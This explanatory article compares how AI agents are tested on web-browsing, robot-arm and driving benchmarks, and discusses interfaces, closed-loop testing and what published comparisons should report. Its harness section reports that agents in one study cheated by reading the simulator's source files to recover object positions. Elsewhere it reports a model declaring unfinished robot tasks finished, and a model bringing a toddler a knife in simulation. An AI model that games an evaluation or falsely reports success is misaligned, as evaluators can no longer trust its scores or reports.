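# Comparing AI agents on web-browsing, robotics and driving benchmarks

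## How web, robot and driving tests work

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by observing an environment and acting on it over many steps. Some agents operate a web browser or a desktop computer, others move a robot arm or drive a car, and researchers test each kind on its own standard sets of tasks. People often compare the scores to argue that AI is ahead in one domain and behind in another. Judging such an argument requires knowing what happens in a single test, because researchers run and score a test on a shopping site quite differently from one at a crossroads.

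*Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots mainly by their environment. A chatbot responds to text with text and gets its feedback from the user. An agent's outputs change something outside the conversation, such as a file or the position of a bowl, and its next input comes from the changed environment.

Most current agents are built around a model, a trained neural network that turns inputs into outputs. A model cannot click or grip anything on its own. The software around it, called the harness, determines what the model observes, which actions it may take and how many steps it gets. An episode is one attempt at one task. It starts from a set state and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of steps. A checker, which can be a program, another model or a person, determines whether the episode succeeded.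 The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the whole goal.

A benchmark packages all this so that different groups can run the same test. For robots and vehicles, the package is large. It includes the scenery and objects, physical rules, task templates, success conditions and evaluation scripts, according to *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

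*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) and *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2023) describe a web test and a robot test with much the same mathematics. The agent receives an observation, usually incomplete, of the environment's state *s* and picks an action *a*. A transition function *T* gives the next state, *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), and the cycle repeats. *LIBERO* adds a distribution of starting states, a limit *H* on the number of steps, and a goal predicate *g*, which returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. The tests differ in many ways that this shared description leaves out, as one episode of each will show.

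### A shopping task on a website

WebArena consists of 812 tasks on working copies of familiar kinds of website: a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and the back office of an online store. Zhou and colleagues host the copies themselves because CAPTCHAs, changing content and changing settings on live sites would make it hard to compare agents fairly. WebArena is more realistic than the earliest benchmarks, which used toy web pages, but more controlled than later ones that send agents onto the open internet.

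Suppose the agent is told to order a certain fax machine. The harness has already logged it in as a customer with a history of more than 35 orders. At each step the agent receives the page's address, the list of open tabs and the content of the tab in front. That content can be raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a shortened outline of the page that gives each element's role, text and properties. In the outline, the page for office electronics lists the product's name, its price ($279.49) and an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1757. The agent emits one command, "click", with that number. The site adds the machine to the basket, and the agent receives the resulting page as its next observation. Other commands type text, scroll, press keys, switch tabs or open an address, and an agent working from screenshots can give coordinates instead of element numbers.

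The page stays the same while the model produces its next output, so Zhou and colleagues limit each episode to 30 steps rather than a number of seconds. (The five computer science students who tried a sample of the tasks took an average of 110 seconds per task.) The agent ends the episode with a "stop" command, adding an answer if the task was a question, or "N/A" if it judges the task impossible. The harness ends the episode early if the agent repeats one action more than three times on the same observation or issues three invalid actions in a row. For a purchase, the checker then looks for the order on the site.

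Each site runs in a Docker container, an isolated package that holds the site's code and database. To undo every order, post and deletion from the last episode, the evaluator deletes the container and starts a new one from the original image. This takes between a few seconds and a minute.

### A tabletop task for a robot arm

LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks that Liu and colleagues designed to study how a robot keeps learning new skills without losing old ones. According to *LeRobot* (2026), robotics researchers now also use it as a general benchmark, usually as four fixed suites of ten tasks each. Agents normally train on demonstrations of the tasks before the test. Liu and colleagues supply 50 demonstrations for each task, which human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm. By contrast, the WebArena agents of 2023 had a page of instructions and two worked examples.

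One LIBERO task reads "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". A short file fully defines the task. It lists a kitchen table, a wooden cabinet, a black bowl and a plate, and sets a small region where each movable object can start. The bowl's region is a square 0.05 units (about five centimetres) wide. Each reset places the objects at new positions within their regions, so episodes differ only by centimetres. The goal is met when two predicates are both true: the top drawer is open, and the bowl is in it. The plate is not part of the goal, so an arm that knocks it off the table can still succeed.

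The agent receives camera images, readings from the arm's joints and gripper, and the instruction. It outputs continuous numbers that move the gripper at the tip of the arm. Many of the newest robot agents are vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into such numbers. *Libra-VLA* (2026), which describes one of these models, reports that the LIBERO training data contains 1,693 episodes and 273,465 frames at 10 frames a second, so an average demonstration lasts about 160 frames, or 16 seconds. Putting a bowl in a drawer therefore takes several times as many outputs as WebArena allows for an entire web task, and each output completes a much smaller part of the task.

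The simulation stops when both predicates are true. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it also stopped after 600 steps, which is one minute of robot time at the rate used in the recordings. The LIBERO arm has no "stop" command, so it can succeed without recognising that it has finished, which a web agent has to do.

### A driving route

Most academic driving tests of this kind run in CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns, traffic and weather. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets up 220 routes in CARLA, each about 150 metres long. Each route contains one of 44 kinds of traffic situation, and each kind appears on five routes with different towns and weather. In one kind, a parked car pulls out in front of the tested car, which has to brake.

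The agent receives images from six cameras that together cover 360 degrees, plus data from lidar (distance measurement by laser), radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. It also receives the route, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* describes as a list of points, each with one of six commands such as "turn left at the intersection" or "move one lane to the right". The points can lie hundreds of metres apart, so the agent has to work out the actual path from its sensors. It outputs a vehicle command (steering, throttle and brake). CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* specifies one command per simulation time step. Jia and colleagues recorded their training data at ten frames a second.

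A route file fixes the start, the destination, the weather and the traffic situations, and loading it resets the scene. The route ends when the car arrives or strays more than 30 metres from the route, when the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, when its code produces an error, or when time runs out. A collision does not end the route, so in CARLA a car can hit a pedestrian, lose points and drive on. However, Jia and colleagues count a route as a success only if the car reaches its destination in time and without any infraction.

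Driving routes vary widely in difficulty, partly because long routes combine many traffic situations. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that CARLA's official validation routes average 12.4 kilometres, about 80 times the length of a Bench2Drive route in the same simulator. Difficulty also depends on whether the towns are familiar. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) describes Bench2Drive as closer to a training benchmark because its towns appear in the tested models' training data.

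### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All these episodes are closed-loop tests, meaning that each action changes what the agent observes next. An open-loop test compares the agent's outputs with a recording, so the outputs don't affect what it observes next. The usual recording for driving is nuScenes, a collection of real drives which *CLEAR* (2026) describes as 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, at two frames a second. The model receives the sensor data up to some moment and predicts where the car will be over the next few seconds. The evaluator measures the L2 error, which is the distance between the predicted positions and those the human driver reached, and often also how frequently the predicted path would have hit something.

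Open-loop tests take few resources to run and use real camera images, but they leave out the consequences of a model's errors. If a model steered slightly too far to the right on a road, the car would drift. After a few seconds the model would face a view that its training data hardly contained, and its next output would probably be worse. In an open-loop test, the next frame comes from the human's drive, with the car back in the middle of the lane. Jia and colleagues give this problem (distribution shift) as one reason to distrust open-loop scores. Another is that about 75 per cent of the nuScenes validation frames require only driving straight. A model that received only data such as the car's own position and speed, with no camera images, came close to the L2 error of elaborate systems with full sensor input.

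Web and robot agents can also be tested open-loop. Some older web benchmarks compare the agent's sequence of actions with a reference sequence, but Zhou and colleagues object that this ignores other valid ways to reach the same goal. The robot equivalent compares predicted movements with a demonstrator's. LIBERO makes this comparison during training, then runs the arm to check the outcome, such as whether a bowl ends up in a drawer.

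Some driving tests fall between the two types. *DriveE2E* (2025) rebuilds 15 real intersections inside CARLA and replays 800 recorded traffic scenes in them. The tested car moves freely, so the loop is closed for its own position, but the other vehicles follow their recordings and do not react to it. If it brakes hard, the car behind will not brake in response. Other benchmarks close the loop around real recordings but test only the planning, and give the agent the exact position of everything around it. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* concludes that a rigorous test of a whole driving system, from camera to steering wheel, needs a simulator.

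A paper can report both closed-loop and open-loop results. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses closed-loop success rate and driving score as its main measures on Bench2Drive, and also reports average L2 error, an open-loop measure. Two numbers from one benchmark may therefore measure different things, and only the closed-loop ones measure driving in the ordinary sense.

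A closed-loop test can run entirely in software. Moving from simulation to the physical world replaces the simulated arm or car with a real one, and the next observation comes from an actual table or street instead of a physics engine. *LeRobot*, which presents a widely used library of tools for robot learning, describes complex tasks with a lot of physical contact as hard to simulate. Its developers train on real-world data as far as possible and use simulation mainly for systematic evaluation. Simulated scores do not always carry over to hardware, where results can also depend on calibration, wear and the person who puts objects back between trials.

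### What changes when actions become physical

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when an agent moves from using a computer to using a robot. It divides any agent's work into five functions: Perceive, Anticipate, Plan, Act and Verify. When a robot has to put the bowl in the drawer, Perceive establishes where things are and whether the drawer is shut. Anticipate estimates what a possible action would do, such as whether the arm would block the drawer. Plan sets the order of actions, starting with opening the drawer. Act turns "pull the handle" into movement, and Verify checks afterwards whether the bowl is inside. These functions need not be separate components, so a single network may perform all five.

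Chen and colleagues' framework uses the task step as its unit of comparison. A task step is one operation that advances the task, together with the evidence behind it and the feedback after it. Clicking "Add to Cart" and picking up a bowl are both task steps, but a single output of the robot's controller is not. In their notation, the robot's task-level action *aₖ* expands into a continuous control signal *u*(*t*) that lasts from *tₖ* until the next task step at *tₖ₊₁*, and how it expands depends on the robot's body. The movement must also be feasible: the arm must be able to reach its target without hitting anything, its motors must be strong enough, the risk must stay within bounds, and the movement must fit into the time available. A web agent's click has to meet hardly any such conditions.

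Chen and colleagues then name five constraints of physical action, each of which mainly affects one of the functions. The first, partial observability, makes Perceive harder. A web agent may see only the part of a page that fits the window, but it can scroll to the rest, which will not have moved. A robot's gripper can hide the bowl from its camera during the grasp. In one Bench2Drive situation, a pedestrian hidden among parked vehicles steps out. The agent has to keep an estimate of what it cannot see and correct it when the world changes.

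The results of an action are harder to anticipate when the environment is hard to simulate. A copy of an online shop can run the same kind of software as the real one, and in WebArena the same click in the same state always has the same result. There is no equivalent copy of the friction between a rubber fingertip and a wet bowl. In driving, the vehicle's own motion is fairly easy to compute, but other drivers are harder to predict. Whether the driver in the next lane makes room depends partly on what the tested car does, and replayed traffic doesn't react to the tested car.

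Irreversibility affects Plan. A web agent that opens the wrong page can go back, but a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the damage. Chen and colleagues point out that such damage may be spread over positions, materials and used-up supplies, with no log from which to restore them. The robot has to plan its recovery from the current state. A car that misses a turn can find another route, but it cannot retry after a collision. In such settings, an agent has to consider which mistakes it could still remedy before it acts.

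Acting is complicated by real-time coupling, which means that the world keeps moving while the model computes. A shopping page usually stays the same for a minute, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 14 metres during each second of computation. Robot developers often deal with the delay by having the model produce a short run of movements, called a chunk, and compute the next chunk while the arm executes the current one. The arm therefore briefly acts on an old image, so longer chunks slow its reactions, though they also make its motion smoother.

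Simulated tests can remove the need to respond in real time in ways that are easy to miss. LIBERO limits the number of steps rather than the time. According to CARLA's documentation for agents that use ROS, a common robotics software framework, the simulator by default waits for the current frame's command before continuing. In an example CARLA result file, a route lasted 85.55 seconds on the simulated clock and 21.034 seconds on the computer's. Because the simulated clock stops for the model, an agent that needs three seconds per frame can score as well as one that needs a twentieth of a second, although only the faster one could drive a real car.

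The fifth constraint, unverifiable outcomes, concerns Verify. A program can check whether an order went through by looking it up in the shop's database. A robot has only its sensors, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a grasp that looks right but is unstable. LIBERO's checker avoids this problem by reading the simulator's internal state, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. In driving, it is easy to confirm that the car arrived, but much harder to tell from an uneventful trip whether it left a safe gap or was just lucky. Only 3 of the 64 benchmarks in the survey explicitly score the agent's own judgement of success.

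The table shows how the domains differ in practice. Its cost entries list types of expense rather than amounts because, as Lai and colleagues note, most benchmark papers do not report comparable budgets, working hours or robot time.

| | Website | Robot arm | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | One command at a time, at no fixed rate; at most 30 per task in WebArena | About 10 a second in LIBERO recordings | One command per simulator step; 10 frames a second in Bench2Drive recordings |
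| Cost of a trial | Computing, plus a reset of up to a minute | In simulation, computing; on hardware, robot time and a person to reset the scene | In simulation, computing; on the road, a vehicle, a route and usually a safety driver |
| Reversibility | Complete on a self-hosted copy, partial on a live site | Complete in simulation; on hardware, only if nothing breaks or spills | Complete in simulation; none after a real collision |
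| Time pressure | Usually none | Moderate, higher when objects move or slip | Constant |
| Consequence of failure | Wrong order, lost data or money | Broken objects, damaged arm, possible injury | Injury or death |

The columns overlap. Digital actions, such as making a payment or sending an email, are often irreversible. Chen and colleagues also note that outside services, permissions and final transactions can limit a web agent's options as well. Web tasks can involve time pressure too. Dragging a slider or a video timeline to the right spot requires continuous correction, and one recent web agent does this with a method for generating movements taken from robot models.

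Web, robot and driving tests differ as much in whether they are live or simulated as in whether the agent works on a screen or controls a body. A simulated robot arm can drop the same bowl a thousand times, because the software puts the bowl back on the table after each attempt. An agent using a real credit card in a real shop may have only one attempt. WebArena and LIBERO both run in software that an evaluator can reset at will, so a gap between their scores cannot by itself measure the difficulty of the physical world.

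## Deciding what is compared, and holding the interface fixed

A web score and a robot score can differ because of the model, the harness, the tasks or the environment. How to interpret the gap depends on which of these stayed the same. Evaluators make three kinds of comparison, and each supports a different claim.

The strictest comparisons use the same model and interface in both domains. Any gap in performance then comes from the tasks and their environments, or from an interface that suits one domain better, rather than from differences in the model or controls. Such comparisons are rare because websites and robot arms normally need different inputs and outputs.

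More often, evaluators keep the model but change the harness. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written tests, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. This supports the claim that a text test can badly overestimate how safely a model will behave once it controls a robot. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the task of moving around a house and how much from the camera images and control tools that replaced the text. Someone deciding whether to put a model in a robot may not need to separate these effects, since the robot will always come with a harness.

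The loosest kind of comparison places different systems on a shared scale. A web agent and a self-driving car usually share neither a model nor an interface, but an evaluator can still measure how close each comes to human performance. The result describes the state of the technology in each domain, but it also reflects how much data, money and hardware each developer had, so it cannot show that driving is inherently harder than online shopping.

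People often support a claim with the wrong kind of comparison. Suppose one company's web agent completes 80% of its tasks and another company's robot completes 30% of its own. The figures are some evidence of which product is closer to being useful, but they don't show that a model that is good with websites is bad at controlling a robot arm, because no model did both.

### ICLWorld: one model, one interface

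In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the LIBERO team, built a benchmark for the strict comparison. Its 160 tasks test in-context learning, which means picking up a new rule from the instructions or a demonstration, without retraining. Of these tasks, 75 are in web applications, 35 are on a desktop computer, and 50 have a simulated two-armed robot handle objects on a table.

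Each task combines a goal with a rule about how to reach it, and the rule has three versions. In one robot task, the goal is to set two drawers open or closed. Version A requires opening only the upper red drawer, version B only the lower blue one, and version C both. In one computer task, the agent rewrites three customers' notification drafts. Under version A, each draft starts with a small letter and continues in capitals. Version B reverses this, and version C capitalises the first letter of every word. The starting situation is the same for all three versions, so an agent that acts out of habit can satisfy at most one. The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of someone applying it without explanation.

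As a control, Liu and colleagues also gave three of the models the goal but not the rule on a subset of 54 tasks. The models succeeded on 3 to 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks, and the few successes were lucky guesses. In a task about merging conflicting records, for example, the workspace contained a file of timestamps, and all three models kept the newest values, which happened to be what the rule required. The control matters for comparing domains because it rules out the possibility that models score high on web tasks simply because they had already learned the right behaviour from the many websites in their training data.

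To hold the interface fixed, Liu and colleagues wrote a harness called UIverse, which shows every environment as a graphical interface. For a web application or the desktop, this is the ordinary screen, and the agent sends clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. For the robot, it is a control panel with pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and buttons that move each arm along its axes, rotate it, and open or close the gripper. The agent picks a button, sets a step size or an angle, and can queue several actions before pressing "Commit". The simulator then computes the joint movements, runs the physics and pauses. The agent gets the new camera views and a note on whether each motion was completed or blocked. It never receives the objects' positions, so it has to infer them from the pictures.

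Each model ran inside its own command-line agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with the built-in tools switched off. A difference between two models' results could therefore come partly from that software. The comparison between computers and robots does not have this problem, because each model used the same software for both.

The table gives success rates in per cent for rule version C. The number before each slash is for rules given as text, and the number after it for rules given as video.

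| Model | 110 computer tasks | 50 robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 / 81.8 | 26.0 / 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 / 77.3 | 24.0 / 28.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 / 29.1 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 / 14.5 | 12.0 / 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5 / 28.2 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2 / 24.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Every model did much worse on robot tasks than on computer tasks. The two-point difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks with text rules amounts to a single task and could be chance, but the gap between domains is far too large for that. The gap remains when partly completed tasks earn credit, with Claude Opus 5.5 averaging 84.5% on computer tasks and 32.3% on robot tasks.

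### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

An agent could fail a robot task because it misread the demonstration or because it could not do what the demonstration showed. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues asked each agent a multiple-choice question about the rule after it had inspected the demonstration and before its first action. They asked the question in a separate branch of the conversation, so the answer could not help or mislead the agent during the task.

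On the 17 robot tasks in the subset, across all three rule versions, GPT-6 Astra answered 50 of 51 questions correctly (98%) and completed 10 of 51 runs (about 20%). GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and completed 6% of the runs. On the computer tasks in the subset, GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of the questions correctly and completed 58% of the runs. The 58% is lower than its score in the table because it did worse under rule versions A and B. GPT-6 Astra therefore recognised the rule about equally well in both domains, and the difference in completion rates arose after it had done so.

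For example, in one run GPT-6 Astra had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a demonstrated order. It answered the rule question correctly and picked up the right block first, but the block did not settle into its cell. The agent tried several times to grasp it again, then gave up and reported that it could not correct the block's position. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually detected that something had gone wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared the task finished when it was not.

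"Execution" still includes finding the object in the picture, choosing a grasp, moving precisely and noticing a slip. Two benchmarks that test only robots help to show which of these cause failures. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes ten tasks in which the movement is deliberately simple and the difficulty lies in picking the right object, such as the heaviest of several identical-looking mugs. All seven agents chose the right object in all three attempts on at least nine of the ten tasks, but four of them reliably completed the movement on three tasks or fewer. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures on longer tasks by cause. Only 2 to 6% of attempted subtasks ended because the agent misunderstood the scene. The other failures came from a poor plan for the movement, such as approaching a block from above when that grasp cannot work, or from carrying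 out a good plan a few millimetres off.

These results make it unlikely that the ICLWorld gap comes mainly from a failure to understand instructions or recognise objects. But a multiple-choice question is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an agent can pick the right description of a rule without working out what it implies for a robot arm in a particular position.

### What the controlled comparison leaves open

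In ICLWorld's robot tasks, the demonstrators filmed their hands in the real world, but the agents acted in a physics simulation. The simulation's pauses remove time pressure, which could make the scores too high. But simulated contact can make an object slide or jam when a real one would not, which could make the scores too low.

Liu and colleagues also did not match the tasks for difficulty. They label 24 of the 50 robot tasks as hard, but only 37 of the 110 computer tasks. If the robot set had the same mix of easy, medium and hard tasks as the computer set, the robot score of Claude Opus 5.5 would rise from 26 to about 29% with text rules, and from 28 to about 36% with video. That is still less than half its computer score. This partial correction assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both domains. They can't mean exactly the same thing, because an easy computer task involves applying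 a rule to several items in one application, while an easy robot task is a simple manipulation. A person completed every task version through UIverse before release, so all of them are possible, but people may not find them equally hard. To say that robot tasks are harder for AI in particular, one would also need to know how much harder these tasks are for people.

The remaining objection is that UIverse, though the same in both domains, may not be equally good in both. Web pages are designed to be clicked. Steering an arm with buttons and step sizes while judging depth from three flat pictures is an unusual way to pick up a block, and a model may have seen little of it in training. If so, holding the interface fixed has put the model at a disadvantage on the robot tasks, and with better controls it might do almost as well on them as on computer tasks.

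### Other ways of connecting a model to a robot

Several research groups have connected the same or similar models to robots through other interfaces. None of them used ICLWorld's tasks, so their results can't show exactly how many points models lose by using UIverse, but they do show how much the choice of interface can matter.

Buttons and small steps need not be a serious obstacle. *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness in which the model controls the robot with short named commands, each of which moves the gripper one step, turns it, opens it or closes it. A separate program for each type of robot converts the command into motion. The same commands can appear as labelled controls in a graphical interface that both people and computer-use agents can operate. Chen and colleagues report that models using this harness outperformed representative vision-language-action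 models and other agent systems. However, their harness does more than UIverse. It can plan subtasks, adjust the step size as the gripper gets closer, describe the robot's state in words and recover automatically from a failed grasp.

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model rehearse each movement with a virtual gripper in a three-dimensional picture of the scene. The model clicks on a point, shifts and rotates the virtual gripper, checks the result from another angle, and sends the command to the real gripper only when the position looks right. It can therefore correct a bad guess before the robot knocks something over. With this interface, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 60 trials across six simulated tabletop tasks. When it had the same images but had to send each target straight to the robot, it succeeded in 93% of trials. The weaker models gained far more from the interface.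 On a physical robot with a mobile base, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, on tasks that included folding a towel and pulling a lamp's chain.

Comparing a robot score of 96 or 100% with ICLWorld's 24 to 28% for the same model has little value, because Hu and colleagues' tasks are different. The same problem arises within LIBERO, the tabletop benchmark described in the previous section. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models that commanded the gripper directly completed at most 5.5% of LIBERO tasks, while the VIA interface reached 96.7% on three tasks from the same benchmark. Sharma and colleagues cite both figures and conclude that they cannot be compared, because each study chose its own tasks, models and interface.

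Sharma and colleagues therefore ran the same 22 tasks through VIA and through another interface, which gave the model colour and depth images from several cameras and carried out its movement commands immediately. The table shows their results alongside those of two other experiments in which only the interface changed. The percentages can be compared only within a row, because Sharma and colleagues count completed subtasks, while Diao and colleagues count a task only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts.

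| Experiment | Model | Plainer interface | Richer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: virtual gripper added | GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Sharma and colleagues: virtual gripper in place of direct commands | GPT-6 Astra | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.8% | 43.6% |
| Diao and colleagues: force and depth readings added | GPT-6 Astra | 30% | 70% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 30% |
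| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 20% |

VIA, a more convenient way of giving commands, made little difference for the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, and raised the cost of a trial from about $14 to about $32. Changing the model mattered much more. Using VIA on the same subtasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14%.

What a model can sense can also affect its score. Diao and colleagues let the agents control the arm with its native movement commands, up to 50 at a time, and varied the information they received on ten short tasks. With colour images and the positions of the joints and gripper, GPT-6 Astra reliably completed three of the ten. Adding readings of forces, torques and speeds raised this to five, and adding depth measurements raised it to seven. This matters for ICLWorld because Liu and colleagues' description of the UIverse panel includes camera pictures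 and the state of the arms but no depth measurements. Adding them might well raise the robot scores. If the gain were the same 20 points that depth brought in Diao and colleagues' test, which is only a guess, GPT-6 Astra would reach 44 to 48% on ICLWorld's robot tasks, closing a good part of the gap but not most of it.

### Letting the model write a program

A model can also control a robot by writing code. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to write Python programs for seven simulated manipulation tasks. The programs call ready-made functions for seeing and moving, and the experiment varied how much those functions do. At the high level, one function may perform a whole operation that would otherwise take a page of code. At the low level, the model gets basic functions, such as one that finds an object in an image from a description and one that calculates the joint angles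 for a given gripper position.

Average success rose steadily as the functions handled more of the task. High robot scores in general may therefore partly reflect programmers' work. If a programmer has already written a function that grasps a cube, a model that calls it gets credit for solving the grasping problem. The same would happen on a web benchmark that gave agents a single command to complete the checkout.

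Fu and colleagues also tested seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience programming robots. Using the same functions, they wrote programs that reached an average success rate of 88.5%, which no model matched in a single attempt. However, the researchers had time to test and debug their programs, and the models in that comparison did not. When a model could revise its code after seeing the results, much of the disadvantage of the low-level functions disappeared. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions, several turns and a written description of what had changed in the scene than with high-level functions and one turn. If an evaluator allows more attempts with one interface than with another, the extra attempts may explain the difference in scores.

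According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), a preprint called ACE-CaP-0 tested programs developed with that model on a physical robot. The programs attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded in 92.1% of trials. The same model completed 26 to 28% of ICLWorld's robot tasks. Part of the difference may well arise because code is a better way to control an arm than an on-screen panel. But the 240 trials tested finished programs, without the model taking part, while in ICLWorld the model has to apply an unfamiliar rule and control the arm itself on 50 different tasks. The preprint is good evidence that Claude Opus 5.5 can help to produce a reliable robot system, but it does not measure the same ability as ICLWorld.

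### Models trained to move robots

If screen controls were the main reason for low robot scores, models that don't need these controls should do much better on the same tasks. Vision-language-action models are the natural test because they output arm movements directly.

Fu and colleagues compared three of these trained models with their own best code-writing system on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes familiar tasks slightly. When objects swapped places, the best of the trained models, π0.5, succeeded in 17 to 38% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks, and the code-writing system in 12 to 26%. When the instruction named a different object, such as the frying pan instead of the moka pot, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of attempts and the code-writing system in 14 to 18%. The other two trained models, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero throughout.

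Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found something similar with a newer model on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5%, the best of 40 trained models averaged 19.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% through the same interface as GPT-6 Astra. Zhang and colleagues gave written task descriptions to the general models but not to the trained ones, which slightly favours the general models. Even allowing for this, specialised models with direct control of the arm were not far ahead on average, although they did better on tasks that demand precision.

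The interface therefore probably explains some of the ICLWorld gap, and its lack of depth measurements may matter most. It is unlikely to explain most of the gap for the strongest models, because systems of several designs still score well below 50% on demanding robot tasks, and better controls helped GPT-6 Astra only a little in the two experiments that tested them. Settling the question would require running ICLWorld's own robot tasks through a second interface. Until someone does that, the figure of 26 to 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 is its score through UIverse and may not be the most it can achieve with a robot.

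### Programming a robot and controlling it

Project Fetch, an experiment by Anthropic, shows how much a result can depend on which part of a robot task the evaluator chooses. In the original experiment of August 2025 (*Project Fetch*, 2025), Anthropic randomly split eight employees without robotics expertise into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make its four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. This involved connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar, writing a program to steer it, tracking its position, detecting the ball and getting the robot to retrieve the ball by itself. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1.

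In phase two of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 on its own. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

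We can infer little about controlling a body from this large difference, because the tasks consist mostly of finding out how an unfamiliar device communicates and writing software for it. The robot's own software moves the legs. The human times also come from only two teams of beginners, who spent part of the day pursuing wrong approaches. The team without Claude believed incorrect information online, dismissed the easiest way to connect to the robot and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

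Claude did less well at the fetching itself. Its program could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not with enough control to bring it back. People managed this after some practice, nudging the ball gently and correcting its course. But they were watching the ball and steering the robot by hand, while Claude had to write a program that would do it automatically, so the results don't show that Claude is worse at moving the ball precisely. Neither human team managed to write a program that could fetch the ball, though an Anthropic researcher with more experience of robots later did.

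A fair comparison would compare programs to programs, or people using a controller to a model that steers the robot live. On the programming task, the model and the beginners both failed, and an expert succeeded. Ilie and colleagues did not ask the model to use the hand controller in phase two, so that phase did not test live steering.

### What a published comparison has to state

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know what produced each score. For the model, they need to know the exact version, the reasoning setting (most current models have one), and any training on the test's own tasks. A vision-language-action model trained on 50 demonstrations of a task and a general model that has seen none may get the same score for very different reasons.

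The description of the harness should name the agent software and its version, as Diao and colleagues do when they treat each of their seven agents as a pair of model and harness. It should also list what the agent can observe, which commands it can give, which ready-made functions perform part of the task, and what access the agent has to files and the internet. Hu and colleagues had to block general file access because their agents sometimes cheated by reading the simulator's source files to recover the exact positions of objects.

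The budget includes the limits on steps, time and attempts, any practice allowed, and preferably the cost. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model first gets five practice attempts at every task with a simulated robot. The test itself uses ten new scenes, and the model can bring nothing from its practice except its own notes and code. A score from that test is not comparable with one from an agent attempting a task for the first time, even if the robot and the tasks are the same. The same applies to demonstrations. When Sharma and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra one successful episode before each of five tasks, its score rose from 53.5% to 73.0%.

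The main hardware fact is whether the robot was real or simulated, followed by the type of robot, its cameras and other sensors, and whether the world kept moving while the model computed. Hardware can also change the interface. Hu and colleagues had to replace their three-dimensional view with flat images on the physical robot, because its lidar measured depth at only a few scattered points. If people helped during the trials, for instance by approving commands or putting objects back, the description should include what they did.

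All this can fit into a sentence or two. For ICLWorld, one could write that Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code at high reasoning effort with the built-in tools switched off, completed 13 of 50 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The model had text rules, three camera views and an on-screen control panel, the simulation paused while it computed, and the step limit ended none of its failed runs. This is longer than "26% on robotics", but it shows readers which other scores the result can be compared with.

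## Using human working time as a common scale

One way to compare a web agent with a self-driving car is to measure tasks by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses this idea to define an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025 and extended it to other domains that July.

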